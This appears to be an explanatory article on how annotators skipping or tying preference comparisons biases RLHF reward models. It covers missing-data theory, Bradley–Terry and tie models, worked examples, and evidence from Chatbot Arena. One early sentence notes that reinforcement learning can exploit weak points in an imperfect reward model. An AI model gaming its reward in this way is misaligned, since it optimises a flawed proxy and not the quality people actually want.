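# Shadow variables and skipped preference labels in RLHF

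## Preference labels, reward models and missing data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers mainly use it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They want answers that are clear and tactful. Nobody can write a formula for those qualities, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices, fit a second model (the reward model) that scores answers in line with them, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

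Annotators, the people who choose between paired responses, sometimes skip a pair. When they skip for reasons unrelated to the answer they would have given, the developer only loses some data. But if they skip because of that answer, the recorded choices misrepresent the missing ones, and the reward model will be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians have worked on this problem in surveys and medical studies for about fifty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

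### From a comparison to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), written for statisticians, describes the three stages of the standard RLHF pipeline. In the first, a pretrained language model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. In the second, developers fit a reward model to people's choices. In the third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and training can exploit its weak points instead of improving the answers. A mistake in the second stage therefore carries over into the third.

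RLHF is now one of several stages of training that follow pretraining. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, but skipped labels are missing data for them too.

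In a comparison, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The first response is "Jacob Zuma". The second gives Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of the model's last update and includes a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. The preference label, written Y, is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second, so here Y = 0.

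Many interfaces ask how much better one response is, not just which is better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before fitting a model. The data are mostly private and expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so outsiders have little chance to see who skipped which comparisons.

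### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, developers need some assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward, a single number for how good it is as an answer to its prompt. The reward gap Δ is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

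P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula can also be inverted. If a share p of annotators prefer the first response, then Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of that share. Disagreement between annotators therefore shows how large the gap is.

Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Writing pᵢ for the model's probability that Yᵢ = 1 in comparison i, developers maximise the log-likelihood

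Σᵢ [ Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ].

Suppose the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's. If the annotator prefers the first response, the more likely outcome under the model, the comparison adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum. If the annotator prefers the second, it adds log 0.27, or −1.31. Fitting adjusts the rewards to maximize the sum.

The reward usually comes from a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, as Liu and colleagues explain, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, for instance). The gap between two responses' rewards is then the same weighted sum of the differences in their features, and fitting the reward model is an ordinary logistic regression. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to both rewards changes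 nothing, so labels can be used to estimate how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is on an absolute scale.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives three conditions under which preference labels settle this. First, the recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair. Second, no hidden factor may affect both which texts a person sees and what that person likes. Third, every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing. The second condition can easily fail. For example, medical experts who write their own prompts will get answers full of jargon, and they are also the most likely to approve of it. The setup assumes that every comparison has a label, so it does not cover skipped labels.

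### Three kinds of missing label

Let R, the response indicator, be 1 if the annotator's label is recorded and 0 if the annotator skipped. Let X be whatever the analysis holds fixed, which may be the full text of the prompt and both responses or a coarser summary such as the topic. X and R are available for every comparison, but the label Y is available only when R = 1.

For a skipped comparison, Y means the answer the annotator would have given if pressed. This assumes that such an answer exists, which is not a trivial assumption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding any preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator skips because they have no view, Y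 is only whatever a forced choice would have produced, and recovering it may not be very useful.

The standard classification of missing data goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which is about when an analyst can safely ignore the process that makes data missing. The classification applies to preference labels as follows.

- Labels are missing completely at random if the chance of a skip is the same for every comparison, whatever X and Y are. Example: a server fault wipes out a random tenth of the day's labels.
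- Labels are missing at random if the chance of a skip may vary with X but, given X, does not depend on Y: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Example: annotators skip long pairs more often than short ones, but among pairs of equal length those who would have chosen the first response skip as often as those who would have chosen the second.
- Labels are missing not at random if, even given X, the chance of a skip depends on Y or on something unrecorded that is tied to Y. Example: annotators who like the ruder of two responses skip the comparison so as not to admit it.

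"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because it covers any amount of systematic skipping as long as X accounts for it, not just random losses like the server fault. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that researchers use the phrase in two senses. The weaker sense concerns only the dataset in hand, while the stronger one, which the formula above expresses, concerns every dataset the same process could have produced. They also point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and instead used the phrase "observed at random".

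Whether labels are missing at random depends on the choice of X. Suppose annotators skip whenever the first response runs over a page, and long responses tend to win. If X is the full text, it includes the length, so the labels are missing at random. They are missing not at random if X is only the topic, because within a topic the skips fall mostly on comparisons that the first response would have won. Strength of preference can cause a similar problem. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introductory text, gives an example of data missing not at random from opinion research, in which people with weaker opinions respond less often. One would expect much the same of an annotator comparing two nearly equal responses.

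### Why more data does not settle it

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. With skipped labels, the data consist of the answers, the skips and X. In *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, Miao, Ding and Geng (2015) write that identification requires the distribution of the recorded outcomes to be compatible with only one joint distribution of Y and R. If two different populations would produce the same records, it is impossible to tell from those records which population they came from.

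In an invented example, a thousand annotators see the same pair of responses, so X (here the full text) is constant. Of these annotators, 420 say the first response is better, 180 say the second is, and 400 skip.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Would prefer the first response | 700 | 500 |
| … and answered | 420 (60%) | 420 (84%) |
| Would prefer the second response | 300 | 500 |
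| … and answered | 180 (60%) | 180 (36%) |
| Skipped | 400 | 400 |
| True share preferring the first | 70% | 50% |
| True reward gap Δ | 0.85 | 0 |

In population A, people skip regardless of their preference, and more of them prefer the first response. In population B, opinion is evenly split, but those who prefer the second response tend to skip. The developer receives the same records from both, with 42% for the first response, 18% for the second and 40% skipped. Even a million annotators would not help the developer tell the populations apart, because the percentages would stay the same. There are three unknowns, the true share and the response probability π for each of the two labels, but the records supply only two independent numbers.

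Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any model in which data are missing not at random has a partner in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well. The two differ only in what they predict for the missing values. In the example, population A is the partner of population B. A statistical test can therefore find evidence for one kind of missingness over the other only within an assumed family of models, and the data cannot confirm that the family is right.

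Assuming a particular form for the outcome's distribution and for the chance of recording it may not be enough. Miao and colleagues show this with two models of a continuous outcome that produce identical recorded data. In one, the outcome is normally distributed with mean 1 and high values are more likely to be recorded. In the other, the mean is 2 and high values are less likely to be recorded. Both have the same standard deviation and the same logistic form for the chance of recording. Knowing the direction of the effect is enough to tell these two models apart, but direction is less informative for a binary label. If the developer in the example knew that people who favour the first response answer more readily, the true share would have to be below 70%, but it could still be 69% or 50%. Determining the share requires other information. One possible source is a shadow variable, a recorded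 quantity that predicts the missing label but has no separate influence on whether it is missing.

### Bias and precision when the skips are dropped

The easiest way to handle skipped comparisons is to leave them out. Statisticians call this complete-case analysis, and Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, note that it is the default in all statistical software. For a reward model, it means summing the log-likelihood only over comparisons with R = 1. In the example, it gives 420 out of 600, or 70%, and a reward gap of 0.85, which is correct for population A but badly wrong for population B.

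Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Write π(1) for the response probability of annotators who would prefer the first response and π(0) for that of annotators who would prefer the second. Among answered comparisons the log-odds of preferring the first response are

Δ + log( π(1) / π(0) ).

In population B the second term is log(0.84 / 0.36) = 0.85, which accounts for the whole apparent gap. The term is zero when π(1) = π(0), that is, when labels are missing at random given X. This agrees with Rubin's general result for likelihood-based methods, which also requires the parameters governing the skips to be distinct from those governing the labels.

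Skipped labels do less harm in one case, when the chance of a skip depends only on the label. The error is then the same constant in every comparison, and Carpenter and Smuk point out that it biases only the constant term in a logistic regression, not the feature weights. The usual reward model has no constant term, so a developer would have to add one to get this protection.

Bias and efficiency are separate questions about answered labels. Bias concerns whether the labels point to the right preferences, and efficiency concerns how precisely they do so. Carpenter and Smuk also separate the two, and they show that when only the outcome is missing, and it is missing at random, the incomplete records contain no information about the regression, so leaving them out loses no precision. A skipped comparison could have had either label, so its contribution to the likelihood is P(Y = 1 | X) + P(Y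 = 0 | X) = 1, whose logarithm is zero.

The developer has lost the labels themselves, which in population A raises the standard error of the 70% estimate from 1.4 percentage points with a thousand answers to 1.9 with six hundred. The standard error for population B is also 1.9 points, but the estimate is 20 points too high. Collecting more answers from population B would reduce the standard error but not the 20-point bias.

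## What a skip can depend on: the text, the chosen side or the strength of preference

An annotator who skips a comparison may say it was too hard. That explanation could have at least three causes, each with a different effect on a reward model fitted to the remaining answers.

- Visible difficulty: the pair is hard to judge, for example because both responses are long computer programs. The chance of a skip depends on the text.
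- Avoided verdicts: the annotator knows which response is better but would rather not say so. The chance of a skip depends on which side would have won.
- Weak preference: the annotator leans one way, but too slightly to commit. The chance of a skip depends on how strongly the annotator feels about this pair.

The developer's records show R = 0 in all three cases.

### Difficulty in the text

Suppose two answers to a coding question are each 300 lines long. Many annotators will skip the pair, whichever program they would have chosen after reading both, so the labels are missing at random given the full text. Because the reward model also takes the full text as input, complete-case analysis estimates the right rewards if the model is flexible enough to represent them, though the model has fewer long programs to learn from.

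But difficulty also depends on the reader. Suppose a medical question has one correct answer and one that only sounds good. Half of the annotators are nurses, of whom 90% prefer the correct answer and 90% respond. The other half have no medical training. They split evenly, and 40% respond. In both groups, annotators are equally likely to respond whichever answer they prefer. Overall, 70% of annotators prefer the correct answer, but it wins 78% of the recorded labels. Given the text alone, the labels are missing not at random, because nurses are more likely both to respond and to choose correctly. If the developer records each annotator's training and adds it to X, the labels are missing at random again.

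### Avoiding an awkward verdict

Suppose annotators compare a cruel joke with a mild one, and those who find the cruel joke funnier answer half as often as the rest. This shifts the log-odds among the recorded labels by log 2, or 0.69, towards the mild joke. If 60% of annotators find the cruel joke funnier, it gets only 43% of the recorded labels, so the mild joke has the majority.

A constant term in the reward model does not correct this error, because the cruel response sometimes comes first in the pair and sometimes second, and the error changes direction with it. If annotators behave this way on every such pair, the error ends up in the weight on cruelty. In a linear reward model with a feature equal to 1 for cruel responses and 0 for others, that weight is 0.69 too low. The model still fits the recorded labels well, so its accuracy on them would not reveal the error.

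### Skipping when the preference is weak

Explaining why annotators skip close calls requires a model of what happens before they answer. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his model, each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the item with the stronger impression. The law covers tasks that do not allow people to answer "equal".

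Call the difference between the two impressions U, the felt strength. It equals the reward gap plus noise:

U = Δ + noise.

The noise stands for everything that makes annotators differ over the same pair, such as taste, mood and attention. An annotator who has to choose picks the first response if U is positive and the second if it is negative. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model and logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. The logistic distribution is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal.

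Suppose annotators answer only when the strength of their preference reaches a threshold τ in either direction, and skip when |U| < τ. Rao and Kupper proposed this rule in 1967 for judges who can declare a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues summarise the reasoning in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024): some judges cannot detect differences below a "threshold of sensory perception", so they declare a tie. Applying the rule to skips assumes that a skip is a tie that the annotator had no way to record or did not bother to record.

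Write θ = exp(τ). With logistic noise, the chances of each kind of answer are

P(answers, prefers the first) = P(U > τ) = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + θ)

P(answers, prefers the second) = P(U < −τ) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(Δ)).

Dividing one by the other gives the odds among answered comparisons:

exp(Δ) × (1 + θ exp(Δ)) / (θ + exp(Δ)).

The Bradley–Terry odds are exp(Δ), and the remaining factor is the error from dropping the skips. This factor equals 1 when τ = 0 and nobody skips, or when Δ = 0 and the responses are equally good.

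Here is the result for a thousand annotators when Δ = 1 and τ = 1.

| | Would prefer the first | Would prefer the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 731 | 269 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 500 | 119 | 619 |
| Skipped | 231 | 150 | 381 |

About 38% of annotators skip. Among all annotators, 73% prefer the first response, but the share rises to 81% among those who answer, so a developer who drops the skips will estimate the reward gap as 1.43 instead of 1.

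The threshold is the same for both sides, yet 68% of the people who prefer the first response answer and only 44% of those who prefer the second. Annotators who prefer the second, worse response mostly do so by a small margin, so more of them fall below the threshold. The labels are therefore missing not at random. This is true even when X is the full text, because two people can feel differently about the same pair and the text doesn't record how each one feels.

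### How much the reward gap grows

Under this model the apparent gap is always between one and two times the true gap. To see why, write the apparent gap as log P(U > τ) − log P(U < −τ) and ask how fast it grows as Δ grows. For logistic noise, the first term contributes a slope of P(U < τ) and the second a slope of P(U > −τ). Every possible value of U satisfies at least one of those conditions, and the values between −τ and τ satisfy both. These are the skips. The total slope is therefore

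1 + P(skip).

The apparent gap is 0 when the true gap is 0, so the apparent gap equals the true gap, Δ, multiplied by one plus the average skip rate over all gaps from 0 to Δ. A skip rate is between 0 and 1, so this multiplier is between 1 and 2. The table shows the result for τ = 1.

| True gap Δ | Skipped | Prefer the first, all annotators | Prefer the first, answered only | Apparent gap | Apparent gap ÷ true gap |
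|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 62% | 67% | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 38% | 73% | 81% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 22% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 10% | 95% | 98% | 3.89 | 1.30 |

Many real gaps may fall in this range. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites estimates from ten reward models for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For 83.6% of the dataset's pairs, the average estimated gap between the chosen and rejected responses was between −0.6 and 2.94.

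Dropping the skips does not change which response has the higher reward, but it stretches the gap between them. The size of the gap matters in the reinforcement learning stage, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every gap would have the same effect as halving the penalty. The gaps are also stretched unevenly, which changes the relative weight of different qualities. If a correct answer is worth 3 and a pleasant tone 0.5, correctness counts six times as much as tone in the true rewards but only a little over five times as much in the apparent rewards.

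The apparent gaps do not quite add up either. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two neighbouring gaps each appear as 1.43, which makes 2.87 before rounding, but the gap between the best and the worst appears as 2.74. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that such gaps must add up for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. A developer with enough repeated comparisons could in principle notice the discrepancy, but a different noise distribution would also produce one.

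The upper limit of two depends on the noise being logistic. If the noise is normal, with a gap of half a standard deviation and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, 82% of annotators skip and the apparent log-odds are 2.4 times their true value. At skip rates nearer 40%, the two distributions give similar answers. Developers would struggle to tell which distribution applies because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models are usually very similar.

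It matters more that the thresholds are equal on both sides. Suppose the cruel joke and the mild one are equally funny on average, but annotators choose the cruel joke only if they feel a preference of at least 2 for it, while a preference of 1 is enough for the mild one. Then 12% record a vote for the cruel joke and 27% for the mild one, so the apparent gap is 0.81 in favour of the mild joke when the true gap is zero. When skips depend on both weak preferences and awkward verdicts in this way, they can create a gap where none exists or reverse the sign of a real one.

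Developers sometimes apply a threshold themselves. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who kept pairs in which annotators called one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. The developers were preparing data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so this selection can widen the gaps even when annotators answer every comparison.

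There are still practical reasons to discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues constructed near-ties for translation and summarisation and added them to DPO's training data as if one response had clearly won. The best systems were all trained without the near-ties. However, these experiments measured output quality, and a system can produce good summaries even when its implied reward gaps are too large.

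### When dropping ties does no harm

Davidson's tie model, from 1970, leads to a different conclusion. It gives each outcome a weight:

- exp(Δ/2) for preferring the first response
- exp(−Δ/2) for preferring the second
- ν for a tie, where a larger ν means more ties.

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The odds of the first response against the second are exp(Δ/2) / exp(−Δ/2) = exp(Δ) for any ν, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who drops the ties therefore still estimates the gap Δ correctly.

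Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Adding or removing a "no preference" button therefore does not change the odds between the two responses. Davidson also assumed that ties occur in proportion to the square root of the product of the two responses' chances of being preferred. Chen and colleagues point out that the Rao–Kupper model violates Luce's axiom. Under that model's threshold rule, adding a tie button removes a larger fraction of the weaker response's votes than of the stronger one's.

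*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) shows that Davidson's model splits into two steps. The judge first decides whether to give a verdict, with a probability that depends only on the size of Δ, and then picks a side by the Bradley–Terry formula. The Rao–Kupper model does not split this way, because the same felt strength of preference determines both whether the judge answers and which side wins.

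Davidson's model is therefore a special case of visible difficulty, because the full text determines Δ and Δ determines the chance of a skip. The model does not specify which response an undecided judge would choose if forced to. We can treat the skipped labels as missing at random only if we also assume that those judges would split in the same proportions as the ones who answered.

### Why the answers cannot settle it

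The two models can fit the same records but lead to different estimates of what the people who skipped would prefer. In the example with a thousand annotators, the developer sees 500 votes for the first response, 119 for the second and 381 skips. Both models fit these counts exactly, Rao–Kupper with a gap of 1 and τ = 1, and Davidson with a gap of 1.43 and ν = 1.56. Under Rao–Kupper's threshold rule, 61% of those who skipped would prefer the first response. If Davidson's model holds and skippers resemble answerers, the figure is 81%.

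A developer who kept only the answers knows even less. Under the Rao–Kupper model alone, an 81% share among those answers could come from any true gap from just above 0.72 up to 1.43, depending on τ.

Counting skips over many pairs helps only if the thresholds stay constant. With the values above, if the answered labels for another pair suggest a gap of 2.74, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that 22% of annotators will skip it and Davidson's predicts 27%. A few thousand annotators could be enough to detect that difference if every annotator used the same threshold on every pair. But Cattelan reviews models in which the threshold varies between judges or between the items compared, and such variation could account for a five-point difference. Molenberghs and colleagues' result also applies here, so a model in which labels are missing at random will always fit the records as well as the threshold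 model does.

Where the ties fall doesn't show which tie model is right, either. Both predict that ties are concentrated among closely matched chatbots, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, compared the two approaches on data with recorded ties. Thirty secretaries had compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, using a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Agresti extended Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model to seven categories and fitted both. Both fitted well, with misfit statistics of 49.8 and 48.2 respectively on 53 degrees of freedom, and both ranked the same ribbons best and worst. The dataset is too small to show that the models are indistinguishable in general. A preference dataset with thousands of pairs would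 be a stricter test if its developers had kept the ties.

The choice of model matters little when few people decline to choose. Cattelan describes a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared universities for a semester abroad. In the comparison of London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. These counts give a gap of 0.71 under Davidson's model and 0.65 under Rao and Kupper's. For Barcelona and Milan, 67 students had no preference, and the gaps are 0.24 and 0.20. The relative difference between the two models' gaps is roughly the share of students who had no preference, which was 9% for the first pair and 22% for the second.

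Developers who record ties can fit a tie model, which has a parameter for how readily people declare a tie. Chen and colleagues set it by assuming that people declare a tie half the time when two responses are equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, also fixed the parameter in advance. It adopted a tie model because the plain Bradley–Terry model often gave tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. The estimated gaps depend on the parameter's value, so it would be better to estimate it from the recorded ties.

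### Whether a skipped comparison has a label

So far, we have assumed that every skipped comparison has a label, which is the answer the annotator would give if forced to choose. Another view is that an undecided annotator has no preference to recover.

These views give different targets for the thousand annotators above. If the 381 who skipped would follow their slight leaning, support for the first response is 73% and the gap is 1. If they have no leaning and would toss a coin when forced to choose, support is 69% and the gap is 0.80. If the developer cares only about people who hold a preference, dropping the skips is correct and gives 81% and 1.43.

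Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that the Rao–Kupper model describes people's real attitudes and that annotators who feel a tie but have no tie button toss a coin. A reward gap of 1 then shrinks to 0.80 in the fitted reward model. Dropping the ties would instead inflate the gap. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, a convention that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes in earlier work on chatbot rankings, also gives 0.80. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties to test the assumption on, and used language models to label ties instead.

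The oldest evidence that undecided people lean one way comes from experiments on touch. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, Peirce and Jastrow challenged the belief that people cannot perceive differences below some minimum. According to the entry *Charles S Peirce* in Psi Encyclopedia, a reference work on psychical research, people who said they felt no difference between two pressures still guessed the heavier one correctly three times in five. This is close to the 61% in the worked example, but only because the example happened to use τ = 1. A slight leaning may mean less for preferences, because there is no true value to check them against, as there is for pressure.

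Later studies of perception disagree about how to model undecided people. In the "indecision model", observers whose evidence falls in a middle zone guess. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that these guesses are often biased and that experiments should let observers report indecision. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* tested a version of this model on 19 datasets from a task in which observers judged the direction of a tilt. A rival model with no undecided zone did better on 18 of them, and on all 19 when the indecision model's zone had to be symmetric. This result counts against treating every hard choice as a guess, but it may not carry over to other data, because the test used only datasets in which observers showed a significant bias in their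 decisions.

A biased guess can look like a preference. If the 381 undecided annotators favour whichever response appears first on the screen by 60 to 40, and the better response appears first, its support is 73%, the same as if they really leaned towards it by 60 to 40. If the order is reversed, its support falls to 65% under biased guessing but stays at 73% under a real leaning. Developers can distinguish the two by showing pairs in both orders and comparing the results. Randomising the order without this comparison only makes the biased guesses split evenly between the two responses on average.

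Preferences raise a further doubt because they may change from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", answers that reflect no preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. The annotators were also scoring single responses and had not skipped them.

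Ghafouri and colleagues come close to accepting the forced-choice view for preferences constructed on the spot. They consider someone who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts to have a weak but measurable preference, and think training on it can be defensible. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. Grand and Dittrich, in *Modelling Assumed Metric Paired Comparison Data*, also question forcing a judge to choose between two items when the judge has no preference.

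Forcing people without firm views to choose could add a bias of its own if their guesses tend to go in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average.

The forced-choice answer is a sensible target when annotators would give it again. A developer could test this by returning a sample of skipped pairs to the same people on another day, with the order reversed and no skip button. If they mostly repeat their choices, the skipped comparisons had labels worth recovering. They probably wouldn't repeat their choices for a pair of near-identical greetings.

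## Evidence on why people tie or skip

Developers publish more about ties than about skips. Many interfaces have a button for annotators who don't want to pick a winner, and each press is recorded, but an annotator who closes the page may leave no record. Detailed logs of which tasks went to which annotators are also often missing, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing such data. Most of the evidence is therefore about ties, and it applies to skips only if people skip for similar reasons.

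### Buttons for not choosing

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either response, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's public log of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, so voters did not name a winner more than a third of the time.

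Annotators choose "tie" based on the difference between the responses and "both are bad" based on whether either is good enough, so a person who rejects both may still clearly prefer one. Some annotation schemes also combine several reasons in one option. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option covered wrong responses, malformed ones and pairs that nobody could judge reliably, so a developer with only the labels can't tell whether the responses were poor or the pair was visibly hard to judge.

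Other schemes ask how strongly people prefer a response. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Because slight preferences were especially inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". The Llama 3 developers applied a less strict version of this filter to their training data.

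Developers also disagree about what to do with ties. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, describes two approaches. For instruction-following data, annotators rated both responses and Cohere kept only the pairs with different ratings. In the last stage of training its reward model, however, Cohere included tied pairs from its most trusted data and labelled them 0.5. Such a label adds ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. That sum is highest at p = 0.5, so the label pulls the reward gap towards zero.

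*EditReward* (2025) presents a reward model for image editing. It turns each tie in which the two images were better on different qualities into two training examples with opposite labels, and reports smoother training and better validation results. If a model gives only one overall score, though, two opposite labels have the same effect as a single label of 0.5 with double weight.

*RENEW* (2026) experimented with models that predict how a simulated environment will change. Dropping ties instead of labelling them 0.5 had a small and inconsistent effect across three environments. But the judge was a program that declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. Such a program has no weak preferences, so the result may not carry over to people.

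### Draws between chatbots

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model's rating changes after each contest by

K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K sets the size of the step. A favourite with an expected result of 0.7 therefore loses points after a draw, and its opponent gains them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether this is justified.

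The study used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 contests between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that can process images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. That is close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in the public log, so both probably count as draws in these datasets.

Tang and colleagues went through the contests in order, predicted each result (win, loss or draw) from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, first with every update and then without the updates for draws. The predictions covered draws in both cases. As a control, they also dropped an equal number of updates at random.

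| Rating system | Relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each contest | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2, which tracks uncertainty about each rating | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill, which Microsoft designed for matching Xbox players | 0.5% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The largest was for Elo on the image contests, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Dropping random updates changed almost nothing, so the gains did not come from using less data. TrueSkill gained least, and it was the only one of the four rating systems whose update rule already had a margin for draws.

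To find out when people declare draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. Most other scores made no significant difference, but draws were less likely on the most subjective prompts. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were 4% to 11% rarer in the tenth of contests where the gap was largest.

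These results support part of the visible-difficulty account, because the chance of a draw depended on something in the text. But people declared more draws on very easy prompts, which is the opposite of what that account would suggest, and there was no sign that hard prompts made them give up. People who face two long programs may leave without voting, in which case they would not appear in these data.

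The closeness of two models' ratings predicted little about draws, but this does not count against the idea that people declare draws when their preference is weak. A rating is an average over many prompts, and on some prompts a strong chatbot and a weak one give equally good answers. Both will name Paris as the capital of France, for example, so a voter will have little reason to prefer either answer. Testing the idea would require measuring the gap between the two responses in each contest rather than the gap between the models.

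The accuracy gains also don't show that developers can safely drop ties when fitting a reward model. If people follow the Rao–Kupper threshold rule, the model could get better at predicting winners while still overstating the gaps between responses.

### Close contests and weak preferences

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a much stronger link between ties and how evenly matched two chatbots were. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% when neither chatbot won more than 60% of those votes. The correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

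Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues. Here, closeness was measured by the two models' results against each other, not by their overall ratings, and the main analysis had only 34 pairs of models. The lower tie rates also suggest that "both are bad" votes did not count as ties.

An evenly split vote can hide strong preferences, even in direct contests. For example, Cattelan reprints the votes for all 15 pairs in the Vienna university survey, and four of the pairs stand out.

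| Pair | Split among students who chose | No preference |
|---|---|---|
| Milan and St. Gallen | 49% to 51% | 9% |
| St. Gallen and Barcelona | 52% to 48% | 8% |
| Milan and Barcelona | 44% to 56% | 22% |
| London and Stockholm | 88% to 12% | 6% |

In the two closest pairs, the share of students with no preference was below the average of 11%. Across all 15 pairs, the correlation between that share and the margin was only about −0.4.

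The correlations Cattelan found among the students' preferences suggest why. Students who liked Milan tended to like Barcelona and not to like St. Gallen. The even vote on Milan and St. Gallen therefore came largely from two groups with strong opposite preferences, whereas many students had little preference between Milan and Barcelona. Cattelan fitted a threshold model that allows for these correlations. Its estimates imply that 19% of students would have no preference between Milan and Barcelona and 10% between Milan and St. Gallen, close to the survey's 22% and 9%.

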